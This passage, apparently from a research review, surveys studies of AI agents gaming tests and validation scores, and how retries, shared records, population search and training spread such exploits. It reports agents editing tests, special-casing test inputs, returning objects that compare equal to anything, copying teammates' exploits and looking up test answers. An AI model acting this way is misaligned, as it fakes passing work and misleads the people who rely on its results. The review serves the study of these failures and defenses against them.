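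The experiment shows that feedback can lead a model to exploits that sampling alone would almost never find. The rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work, because an honest report could never earn the reward. The request to reflect may also have contributed to the exploits. Reflection produced no exploits on the most serious task, where the model had to rewrite its own reward function to succeed.

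A more recent experiment found the same pattern in agents that had already seen an exploit. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a test program that a submission could fool, until the models fooled it. The researchers then gave other models three to ten of the resulting files as references, all written for different tasks.

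With files that altered how the test program reported failures, GPT-5.5 copied the exploit in under 1% of its first attempts. When a first attempt failed and the scaffold returned the error trace, GPT-5.5 then used an exploit in about 15% to 25% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from under 4% to between 13% and 19%. The later figures cover only tasks that the model had already failed, which are probably harder than the full set. No group retried without the error trace, so some of the increase may also come from the extra attempts.

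### Tests that no honest program can pass

ImpossibleBench measures exploits without anyone having to judge them. Zhong and colleagues changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification. One version changes a single test to expect a wrong value, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The researchers instructed agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any pass is an exploit.

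A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the changes to the tests. Each version had 103 self-contained problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and 349 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified. For the software issues, Zhong and colleagues checked that both the known correct patch and an empty patch failed the altered tests, and removed the tasks where either passed. They had no standard solutions for the LiveCodeBench problems, so some of those tasks may be solvable.

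ImpossibleBench tested eight models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, and allowed up to ten submissions with feedback on the failed tests. GPT-5 exploited the tests on 76% of the software issues where one expected value was wrong and 54% of those where tests contradicted each other, but on only 2.9% of the self-contained problems where one expected value was wrong. The agents edited the tests, wrote special cases for the test inputs, or returned objects that compared as equal to anything. Some counted how often a test called a function and changed the answer on the second call.

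Allowing multiple submissions raised the average exploit rate on the contradictory software tasks from 33% to 38% and the honest pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many tasks are contradictory. If 30 of every 100 tasks were contradictory, the extra submissions would add about 2.1 honest passes and 1.5 exploits, and the exploit share of all accepted answers would rise from 15% to 16%.

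Having more chances could explain the entire 5-point rise, since the comparison is between one submission and several, with no independent retries to isolate the effect of feedback. But the agents could run the visible tests from a command line before their first submission, so even the 33% includes some feedback.

Zhong and colleagues found that models exploited the impossible version of a task more often when the original task was easier, the opposite of what they had expected. This weakens the assumption that exploits concentrate where honest solutions are hard to find. One possible reason is that an agent has to understand a complicated codebase to fool its tests, just as it does to solve the task honestly.

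### An option to stop

In the standard setup, the instructions for the software tasks told agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, but the scaffold gave them feedback and another turn after each failed submission. Zhong and colleagues then let an agent end the run by submitting a set phrase that flagged the task for a person. On the contradictory software tasks, GPT-5's exploit rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The drop in honest passes on the original tasks was fairly small.

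A simple model shows why an exit can matter so much. Suppose that on each attempt at an infeasible task, an agent writes an exploit with probability $e$ and flags the task with probability $f$. With unlimited attempts, the run ends in an exploit with probability

$$\frac{e}{e+f}.$$

Without the option to flag, $f = 0$ and every run eventually ends in an exploit. If the agent flags ten times as often as it exploits, one run in eleven ends in an exploit. The option helps only if the model uses it, which may be why the results differed so much between models.

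Hiding the tests brought exploits close to zero but lowered the honest pass rate on the original tasks. The honest pass rate recovered when agents could read the tests but not edit them. Read-only tests worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but agents could still write code that special-cased the tests or faked comparisons. The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. On the self-contained problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's exploit rate was 92% under one loosely worded prompt and 1% under the strictest.

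### Newer models

Results for 2026 models on impossible tasks vary even more. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote no exploits in 240 runs and reported the contradictory test in 238 of them, while GPT-5.6 wrote exploits in 86% of its 120 runs. But in *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), Sonnet 5.5 exploited 39 of 90 ImpossibleBench problems with one wrong value (43%), compared with 5.6% for Opus 5.5 and 3.3% for the smaller Haiku 5.5. None of the three passed a problem with contradictory tests.

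Sonnet's rates of 0% and 43% probably differ because the tasks and instructions differed, given how much the wording changed GPT-5's behaviour. So a model has no single exploit rate that a developer could look up and put into the formulas.

In an analysis planned after the main study, Ghosh also examined when the exploits happened. Agents could read the tests, run them and make three submissions. Of 55 exploits, 16 were already in the agent's first version of the code, before any test had run. The other 39 came after at least one failing run, and the median exploit came at the fourth turn.

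The number of consecutive failures didn't predict which runs would end in an exploit. In a randomly chosen pair of runs, one with an exploit and one without, the exploiting run had the longer streak of failures about 52% of the time, where 50% is chance. The figure was 63% in a second set of runs, with a margin of error that included 50%, so a moderate effect is still possible.

This fits the small effect of extra submissions in ImpossibleBench. An agent that can read the tests already has most of the information an error message would give it. Detailed error messages matter more when the tests are hidden, because the agent can gradually learn from them what the tests contain.

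### Giving up on the honest task

An agent that remembers its failures can also conclude from them that the task is probably infeasible.

Some agents did so in Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, a benchmark of 20 very large programming jobs, such as writing a C compiler or porting a major piece of infrastructure software to another language. Agents had between two and ten hours per task. In one run, an agent concluded after about 25 steps that the honest job was infeasible and began arranging for the tests to pass without it. In another, an agent worked on a compiler for about 500 steps, then gave up on some features and wrote code to produce the outputs that the visible tests expected. (Whether such a turn counts as strategy is a separate question.)

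Desai and colleagues used a language model to review 1,300 runs and found attempted exploits in 13.8% of them and submitted exploits in 10.2%. The benchmark's defenses caught all 132 submitted exploits found in the review, so none of these earned a reward. The review may have missed exploits that left no trace.

| Model | Runs | Submitted an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 22.0% |
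| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 0.5% |

A person had written a working solution to every task, so agents that judged a task infeasible were wrong, though they may have been right that they were unlikely to solve it themselves. No agent-model combination solved more than 30% of the tasks. Exploit attempts also used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. But the published figures don't show how many of the 132 exploits followed a judgment of infeasibility, and there was no comparison with agents that couldn't see their failures.

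Agents that find an exploit tend to reuse it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played a series of text games with their earlier games still in context. Three of the five models exploited the games, often only after several wins and losses, and almost always repeated the exploit afterward. The exact rates are uncertain because each model had only 20 runs.

### Seeing other candidates

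Some scaffolds, such as those that use population search, show the model more than its own failures. Others ask a model to merge several answers or keep a shared record of past work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what agents do with such a record in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which used GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each problem came from ImpossibleBench and had one faulty test, and the instructions forbade special-casing test inputs. Agents could open a file of their teammates' code, which in most experiments was labeled accepted or rejected. When the file contained an accepted exploit, 94% of agents wrote one too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. One example was usually enough to have this effect. For the older GPT-4.1, a single accepted exploit raised the rate from 9% to 86%, and three raised it to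 94%.

Labelling the exploit as rejected reduced copying, but most agents still copied it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 exploits, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these exploits wrote their own. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never copied an accepted exploit and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

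The record could influence agents by giving them a method that passes and by suggesting that exploits are acceptable, and the results support both explanations. In support of the first, an unlabelled, anonymous snippet containing a working exploit raised the exploit rate among agents working alone from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. In support of the second, adding one sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests raised the rate among agents with an empty record from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68.

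Two other comparisons are closer to an ordinary retry. When the record presented an accepted exploit as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with 84 of 84 when the record attributed it to a teammate. When agents saw only honest work from six teammates, all of which had failed the faulty test, 14% wrote an exploit, compared with 0% when the record was empty. Seeing only failures therefore made exploits more common, but by far less than seeing a working exploit did.

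In most experiments, Vaid planted the first exploit. This makes the evidence for copying stronger, because agents saw exploits by design and not because their problem happened to encourage them. But it provides little evidence about how often a first exploit would appear without planting. When teams started with an empty record and no planted exploit, 33% of agents wrote exploits in the first round, mostly because of the sentence about acceptance.

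Another limit is that no honest program could pass, so the only successful example an agent could see was an exploit. Hu and colleagues gave a model four candidates for the same task, one of them from an agent trained to exploit, and showed it which had passed before it wrote a final answer. Almost no final answers were exploits when at least one honest agent's candidate had also passed, but final answers were often exploits when none had.

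They also derive a condition for exploits to spread when each new attempt sees $k$ earlier candidates that passed. If a small fraction $x$ of those are exploits, about $kx$ of the new attempts see exactly one. Let $\theta$ be the probability that such an attempt copies it, and $u$ the honest success rate of attempts that see none. The exploit share in the next round is then roughly

$$\frac{kx\,\theta}{u} = \frac{k\theta}{u}\,x.$$

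Exploits spread if $k\theta/u$ is greater than 1, where $k$ is the number of examples shown, $\theta$ is the chance of copying and $u$ is the honest success rate. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, the ratio is about 0.6 on a task with an 80% honest success rate, so exploits die out, but it rises to about 1.7 if the success rate is 30%, and they spread. Showing fewer examples lowers the ratio but also gives the model fewer good solutions to build on.

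A scaffold that runs independent attempts and compares them only at the end prevents one attempt from copying another. A scaffold that retries with feedback has the opposite problem from population search, because it keeps rejected candidates in the context. If a verifier rejects an exploit and the code stays in the context, the next attempt may be a version of it that gets past the verifier. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected exploits from the record would stop the copying.

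Starting with a fresh context might also help. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted exploit on one problem exploited a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. A scaffold could therefore keep some of the benefit of feedback while hiding any exploit code by passing on a short description of what failed instead of the whole record.

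## Do research agents that search for a high validation score find better models or lucky measurements?

Research agents mostly find better models when the scaffold scores every candidate on the same large, hidden dataset. When agents calculate their own scores or can train on the scoring data, the search also selects candidates that score well because of luck, faulty scoring code or exploits.

### Two gaps

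A research agent gets a dataset and a prediction task, such as recognizing plant diseases in photographs, and writes programs that train a model to do it. It can't see the test data that will decide its result, so the agent or its scaffold sets aside part of the labeled data as a validation set, scores each candidate model on it, and submits the one with the best score. The usual benchmark is MLE-bench, which contains 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. Researchers report how often an agent would have won a medal, or the share of human entries it would have beaten (its percentile).

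Two gaps measure the errors in selection. The validation-test gap is the submitted candidate's validation score minus its test score, so it measures how much the validation score overstates the candidate's test performance. The selection gap is the best test score of any candidate in the run minus the submitted candidate's test score. This is how much higher the test score would have been if the agent had submitted its best candidate.

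Luck alone can produce both gaps. Suppose an agent writes 100 classifiers that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The best validation score will average about 87% on 200 examples, 81.4% on 5,000 and 80.4% on 50,000. The excess over 80% is the winner's curse again, and it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. Real candidates make many of the same errors, so the effect is usually smaller. The inflation from an exploit doesn't shrink in this way, because a model that has memorized the validation labels gets a perfect score on a set of any size.

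The selection gap overstates how much is lost by choosing badly, because the best test score is partly luck too. The 100 classifiers are equally good, so no choice among them could be wrong. Yet on a test set of 5,000 examples, the selection gap would still average about 1.4 points.

### Agents that score themselves

Toledo and colleagues (2025) estimated how much AIRA-dojo, an agent that searches over candidate programs, loses by choosing its submissions by validation score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that choosing them by test score would have raised the agent's medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Toledo and colleagues also found that results got worse when the search ran longer, which they attributed to overfitting to the validation data.

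AIRA2, a successor to AIRA-dojo, uses population search. Eight agents work at once, each altering one earlier solution or, 15% of the time, combining two. The scaffold is much more likely to choose high-ranking solutions to alter or combine. In a population of 100, it is about 30 times as likely to pick the best solution as one in the middle.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared two ways of scoring. In the first, agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, as in earlier systems. The second worked as follows:

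1. Before the search, the scaffold splits the labeled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for the search and 10% for the final choice.
2. It hides the labels of the last two parts from the agents.
3. It runs each candidate in a separate container and returns only the score on the search data.
4. After the search ends, it chooses the submission by its score on the data reserved for that purpose.

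The table gives the average percentile on 30 MLE-bench competitions, with standard errors of about 4 points:

| Scoring | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Agents that reported their own scores made no progress after the first day. The others kept improving, even though they had a fifth less training data. The table shows differences of 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72 hours, but the paper's text gives slightly smaller gains of 13.0 and 18.4.

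At 24 hours, 31% of runs won a gold medal with self-reported scores and 32% with hidden evaluation. So self-scoring probably led some runs to submit something very poor, rather than making every submission slightly worse.

One bug shows how this can happen. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, or whether they had called it a tie. The agent's program stored the true outcomes as text but configured the scoring function for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches, so it returned an error of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the predictions were. No later candidate could beat that, so a search that keeps the best score would have submitted a model that was unremarkable at best. This was an ordinary programming mistake, with no sign that the agent meant to cheat.

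In population search, such a scoring bug is worse than a lucky score because later programs can inherit it. The search picks the faulty program as a parent most often, and its descendants are likely to copy its scoring code. A parent's lucky validation split doesn't raise the next candidate's score if each candidate draws its own random split.

### Noise or gaming?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorized data, caused the earlier decline. If the search had been overfitting the search data, test results should have fallen over time when they chose the submission by its search score. Instead the results kept improving, and choosing by the reserved data was only marginally better. The remaining selection gap was about 4 percentile points.

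This is good evidence that the agents didn't overfit to fixed, hidden data. It is weaker evidence of what went wrong when they scored themselves, because the new protocol changed several things at once. It gave every candidate the same split, removed the agents' control of the scoring code, hid the labels and reserved data for the final choice. The improvement could come from removing lucky splits, scoring bugs or deliberate gaming of self-reported scores. Fixing the split while still letting agents score themselves would help separate these causes.

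Only the reserved data were tested separately, and they made little difference. Reserved data protect against the search gradually adapting to the data it is scored on, but the final winner can still be lucky. Comparing only a few finalists reduces that luck. If five of the 100 equally good classifiers were compared on 5,000 fresh examples, the winner's score would be about 0.7 points too high on average, compared with 1.4 points if all 100 were compared.

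### How little the agents need to know

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) measured how much agents adapt to their validation data. Agents based on Claude Opus worked on eight tasks, including image classification and language modeling, with up to several hundred attempts per task. They could submit a model and see its validation score, but not the validation data. Each validation set had at least 5,000 examples. On all eight tasks, validation scores closely tracked scores on a second hidden set, the holdout.

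Bertran and colleagues then replaced the score with a single bit, so the agents learned only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. Holdout results were as good or slightly better on every task. The agents were mostly choosing between strategies whose scores differed by more than the noise, so they didn't need exact scores.

One-bit feedback also gives a mathematical guarantee. Suppose an agent can make at most 50 submissions. All it learns about the validation data is a list of up to 50 yes-or-no answers, and the first is always yes. When it reaches its $j$-th improvement, the number of possible lists is at most

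$$N_j = \binom{49}{j-1}.$$

Once the agent's random choices are fixed, each list leads to one particular model, so the search can only have arrived at one of $N_j$ models. With probability at least $1-\delta_j$, the validation scores of all of them are within

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}$$

of their true scores, where $n$ is the number of validation examples. For the seventh improvement there are about 14 million possible lists. Because only the logarithm of that number matters, the margin with 5,000 examples is just 4.7 percentage points, at 95% confidence for all seven improvements together. The actual differences between validation and holdout scores on the five classification tasks were no more than 1.9 points.

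Another experiment tested whether the winning strategies contained much information about the validation data. A model summarized each strategy in at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then built a new model from the summary and the training data, without access to the validation data or the original code. For 38 of 41 improvements, the new model's validation result was at most 5% worse than the original's. Agents given an empty summary only matched the original agent's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information.

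Thirty-two tokens can't describe the quirks of thousands of validation examples. Most of the gains must therefore have come from general choices, such as the type of network or the learning rate. Bertran and colleagues cite a similar finding about human competitors. A 2019 analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions by Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting to the public leaderboards.

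### When the validation data are within reach

Bertran and colleagues also tried to cause overfitting. They gave agents the validation examples and labels, and told them their sole objective was to maximize validation performance. On some tasks, the researchers also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. Under these conditions, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 improvements.

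These inflated results came mostly from exploits rather than lucky measurements. Agents on every task trained their models on the validation data, including three tasks where the validation set was as large as before. Fresh agents given summaries of up to 128 tokens reproduced none of the 38 inflated results, as expected, because they had no validation data to train on. They also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64 improvements. Rebuilding a winner from a short description could therefore help detect this kind of exploit, though with some false alarms.

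The experiment changed the instructions and the access together, so it doesn't show what agents with access would do under neutral instructions. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that in *CUA-SPEEDRUN*. They wanted a cheaper way to test agents that operate computers, so they asked a coding agent to develop methods that choose 32 of 107 benchmark tasks and use the results to predict a model's score on the full set.

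The coding agent had the results of six models. To validate a method, Aggarwal and colleagues fitted it to five of the models and measured its error on the sixth, repeating this until each model had been left out once. They also tested each method on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw. Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

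The test error comes from a single model, so its small rise means nothing. But the search removed almost all of the validation error with no sign of a better method. Overfitting was easy because the validation set had only six models and the agent had their results. There are about $10^{27}$ ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, and many of them will match six models closely by chance. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the result to repeated selection against the same six models. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the agent kept lucky methods or tuned them to results it already knew.

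### Choosing among separate attempts

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, measured the selection gap for five ways of organizing the search. They used 29 MLE-bench competitions, the open-weight model GLM 5.2 and a limit of 24 hours. Agents reported their own validation scores. The figures are percentiles:

| Search method | Submitted candidate | Best candidate by test score | Selection gap |
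|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts (best-of-n) | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |
| Tree search that balances new and proven branches | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Always improving the best candidate | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Always improving the latest candidate | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| One long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |

The independent attempts produced candidates about as good as those from the long session, but the scaffold submitted worse ones. The 95% intervals for these two gaps, 4.3 to 9.6 and 0.8 to 3.2, don't overlap.

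Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the scores of independent attempts aren't comparable. Each attempt designs its own validation split, so a candidate may win because its split was easy, whereas a long session tends to reuse one split. They didn't test this explanation directly, but they did try three remedies on independent attempts with a 12-hour limit:

| Remedy | Submitted candidate | Best candidate by test score | Selection gap |
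|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict written rules for validation | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| A fixed, hidden validation set | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
| A shared starting program with its own validation split | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

The shared starting program reduced the selection gap mainly by making the best candidates worse, so the submissions didn't improve. A small gap is therefore not a good goal in itself, since a scaffold that produced the same mediocre program every time would have no gap.

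The most surprising result is that the fixed, hidden set reduced the gap by only about one point, although the intervals are wide enough to allow a larger effect. Such a set makes all scores comparable, so it should have removed most of the gap if incomparable splits were the main cause. In AIRA2, a similar change came with a gain of 15 percentile points after a day.

The difference may be partly because a wrong score in AIRA2's population search affects every later candidate that builds on the overrated one, while in independent attempts it can affect only the final choice. The two studies also used different models, and an agent that writes fewer scoring bugs has less to gain from external scoring.

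Another option is to have a language model compare the programs without running them, so that an easy split can't affect the choice. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, gave models two programs and a written analysis of the data. The more accurate model picked the better program in 61.5% of 18,438 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. That is too inaccurate to replace a validation score, but it might help flag a score that looks implausible given the code.

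### Exploits that raise the test score

Neither gap reveals an exploit that also works on the test data. Brilliantov and colleagues found faults in the files for four MLE-bench competitions. In three of them, the files given to agents revealed test answers. One set included the outlines of the structures that agents were supposed to find in images of kidney tissue. They corrected the files for later experiments, but the comparison of five search methods used the originals, so an agent that found the answers there would have looked like one that had built an excellent model.

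Hambardzumyan and colleagues found actual cases when they ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks. Its best solutions beat the published record on 11 tasks. The researchers then read the code and found problems with 5 of the 11:

- On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent downloaded the original dataset and built a table that matched test questions to their answers. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a record of 0.78.
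- On a language-understanding task, the agent trained on a downloaded file that contained the benchmark's test examples.
- On a programming task, it used an existing model that had probably seen the test problems during its own training.
- On two tasks about the meaning of sentence pairs, it started from models already trained on very similar work.

The first two are clear exploits. The last two are doubtful, since choosing a suitable existing model is normal practice, and the researchers objected that the result reflected little new method. AIRA2 ran with the same configuration as on MLE-bench, but hiding labels offers little protection when the answers are on the internet. The six clean records were mostly on tasks where the agent had to train a model from scratch, such as predicting the properties of molecules.

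The audit doesn't show that selection made exploits more common. It covered record-beating solutions, and measuring any increase would also require knowing how common exploits were among the candidates that the search discarded.

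## How does selection within a run differ from training and from selection across deployments?

Selection within a run chooses among a model's outputs without changing the model, so the next run starts from the same base rate of exploits. Training changes the model, so a behaviour selected in one round can be more common in the next. Selection across deployments acts on what people keep between runs, such as prompts, saved notes, scaffolds and the choice of model. It is usually slower and noisier than the other two, but its results can last for years.

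| | Within a run | Training | Across deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | answers, actions or attempts from one model | the model's outputs during training | prompts, memories, scaffolds and models |
| What the selector keeps | the candidates that pass or score highest | changes that make high-scoring outputs likelier | versions that seem to work |
| What later candidates inherit | nothing, or the run's context and files | the weights | text, code and the chosen model |
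| How long it lasts | until the run ends | as long as anyone uses the model or its successors | until somebody replaces it |
| How strong it can get | at most n-fold for one choice among n | a rare behaviour can become near-certain | weak per round, with no fixed ceiling over many |
| How to undo it | start a new run | return to earlier weights or train again | delete the text or code, and find the copies |

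A file that an agent saves in one run and reads in another belongs in the last column, because it outlasts the run.

### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect inheritance. Let $z_i$ be the value of some trait in parent $i$, $w_i$ the number of its descendants, and $\Delta z_i$ the difference between the descendants' average trait and the parent's. Then the average trait changes by

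$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}.$$

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more descendants. The transmission term is the average change in the trait from parent to descendant, counting each parent once per descendant. The equation follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for candies and prompts as well as for animals, but it can't predict anything without numbers for its terms.

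For exploits, let $z$ be 1 if a candidate is an exploit and 0 otherwise. The average of $z$ is then the share of exploits, and the selection term is that share multiplied by the enrichment minus one. If 0.1% of candidates are exploits and an exploit wins whenever one appears among eight candidates, selection raises the share to about 0.8%, so the selection term is about 0.7 percentage points.

In best-of-n sampling, the scaffold submits the winning candidate unchanged, so the transmission term is zero within the run. The next run draws new candidates from the same model. If we treat these as the winner's descendants, the transmission term is −0.7 points, which exactly cancels the selection term.

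Retries with feedback reverse this. Every failed attempt has one successor, so the selection term is zero. None of the failed attempts are exploits, so if 2% of the next attempts are, the transmission term accounts for the whole two-point increase.

In training, the descendants of the selected outputs are the outputs of the updated model. The transmission term is zero if the update reproduces the selected outputs in the same proportions, and negative if the update captures only part of the change. It can also be positive, because a model that learns one exploit may become more likely to try others. Anthropic research published in August 2026 suggests this can happen. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

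### Four rounds of selection and training

With a 0.1% base rate and eight candidates, an exploit that always wins appears in 0.8% of runs. That figure is the same for the thousandth run as for the first. Now suppose the developer collects the selected outputs after each round and trains the model to reproduce them perfectly:

| Round | Base rate at the start | Share after selection | Selection term |
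|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.8% | +0.7 points |
| 2 | 0.8% | 6% | +5.4 points |
| 3 | 6% | 40% | +33.9 points |
| 4 | 40% | 98% | +58.3 points |

After $k$ rounds the honest share is $0.999^{8^k}$, so four rounds of best-of-8 have the same effect as choosing once from 4,096 candidates generated by the original model. Good traits spread just as fast if the scorer ranks them highest.

Two common training methods resemble this procedure. In rejection sampling, the developer draws several answers to each prompt, discards those that fail or score poorly, and trains the model on the rest. Expert iteration repeats the cycle with the updated model. Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced it in 2017 for the board game Hex. Tree search served as the expert, a neural network learned to imitate its moves, and the improved network then guided the next search.

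A scaffold that saves its winning candidates is therefore already producing a training set, including any incorrect candidates that passed the verifier. This is why Rao and colleagues worried about the rising error rate among solutions accepted late.

The example depends on several idealisations, and some of them matter a great deal:

- The exploit always wins. If it were only twice as likely to win as each other candidate, four rounds would raise the rate from 0.1% to about 1%.
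- The model copies perfectly. If each update moved the base rate only halfway to the selected share, it would reach 29% after four rounds and 81% after six.
- The training set is large. With only 100 tasks, there is a 45% chance that the first round selects no exploit at all, and perfect copying would then remove the exploit for good.
- Nobody checks the data. While exploits are rare, a reviewer would have to remove more than seven-eighths of them from each training set to stop the spread.

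The kind of score also matters. If 30% of candidates on a single task pass a pass-or-fail check honestly and 1% pass through an exploit, the first round of rejection sampling raises the exploit share from 1% to 3.2%. Every candidate then passes, so further rounds don't change the share. On an infeasible task, where only exploits pass, one round raises it to 100%.

### How far each method can move a model

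Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to raise the expected score, so it also makes low-scoring outputs rarer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual objective, which subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \tau\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $r$ is the score, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $D$ the KL divergence. The penalty exists because a model that moves too far from the reference may exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The optimal model gives each output $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$. If every exploit scores one point more than every honest answer, training to this optimum multiplies the odds of an exploit by $e^{1/\tau}$. At $\tau = 0.5$, a base rate of 0.1% rises to 0.7%, slightly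 less than best-of-8 could reach. At $\tau = 0.1$, it rises to 96%. The developer's choice of $\tau$ therefore limits this increase in training, while the number of candidates limits it in best-of-n.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, using the same reward models. For the same gain in quality, reinforcement learning moved the model much further from the original, as measured by KL divergence. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. One reason reinforcement learning diverges more is that training can change the model in ways that don't affect its score, such as its choice of synonyms, and every such change adds to the divergence. Best-of-n changes an output's probability only according to how its score ranks.

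The curve of true quality also had a different shape, and the formula that fitted it was

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $d$ is again the square root of the divergence. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal reward-model scores instead, they looked more alike. Reinforcement learning had lower true quality at first but reached a higher peak. A KL penalty didn't improve true quality at a given divergence and acted much like stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings. So a trained model that has moved five times as far as best-of-n hasn't necessarily exploited its scorer five times as much.

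Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes a similar argument for three methods: changing the weights, selecting outputs and editing a prompt that later runs reuse. The paper is an analysis with a small exact calculation and no new experiments on language models. Wahi asks whether the more flexible methods are more open to exploits, but can prove this only for the worst case, and only where one method can reach every output distribution that another can.

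How far a method moves the output distribution also doesn't determine whether it favors outputs the scorer overrates. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, one of which the scorer wrongly rates as perfect. A method that moves the distribution by 0.013 nats can raise that output's share from 33% to 40%, while another that moves it by 0.28 nats can only lower it.

The calculation uses five outputs, with an average true quality of 0.31 before any optimization. If the scorer overrates two rare outputs, best-of-n raises quality to 0.68 at eight candidates, then lowers it to 0.10 at 4,096. A stand-in for prompt editing, which can shift the distribution only so far in one direction, ends at 0.60 because it can't concentrate on the rare outputs. But if the scorer overrates an output that already makes up half of all samples, the same limited method lowers quality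 to 0.04. Limits on optimization protect against rare exploits but do little about common ones, so how common an exploit is before optimization matters more than the choice of method.

### What training does to base rates

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured base rates of exploits in 13 models on multi-step jobs such as repairing datasets, searching logs and speeding up code. The jobs could be done honestly, and the scaffold had no retries. A run counted as an exploit if the logs showed a shortcut, such as copying answers from a metadata folder or making up a result that a later step needed, even if the output was correct. Each job also had a harder version that needed more honest work but offered the same shortcuts.

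| Model | Standard version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The most informative comparison is between the two DeepSeek models, which started from the same pretrained model. The developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero's exploit rate is 23 times V3's, a larger increase than best-of-8 could achieve in one choice. The two training procedures differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. The lowest rates are also less precise than they look. Thaman describes about 60 scored steps per model in each of four job families, so a single exploit would be 1.7% of a family's steps, yet the table of family results gives V3 rates of 0.4% to 0.8%.

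Selection within a run increases the exploit rate that training leaves. If the selector always chose an exploit when at least one of eight candidates was one, V3's rate would rise from 0.6% to 4.7% and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 70%.

All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the harder versions. This supports the assumption that exploits are more common where honest work is difficult, which ImpossibleBench had called into question. Thaman's test is closer to ordinary work in that an honest agent could succeed.

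Training can also lower the rate. Claude Opus 4.5, whose training also includes reinforcement learning, had no exploits on the standard jobs. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reports that biased reasoning has decreased across its production models over time and suggests that newer training environments are the reason.

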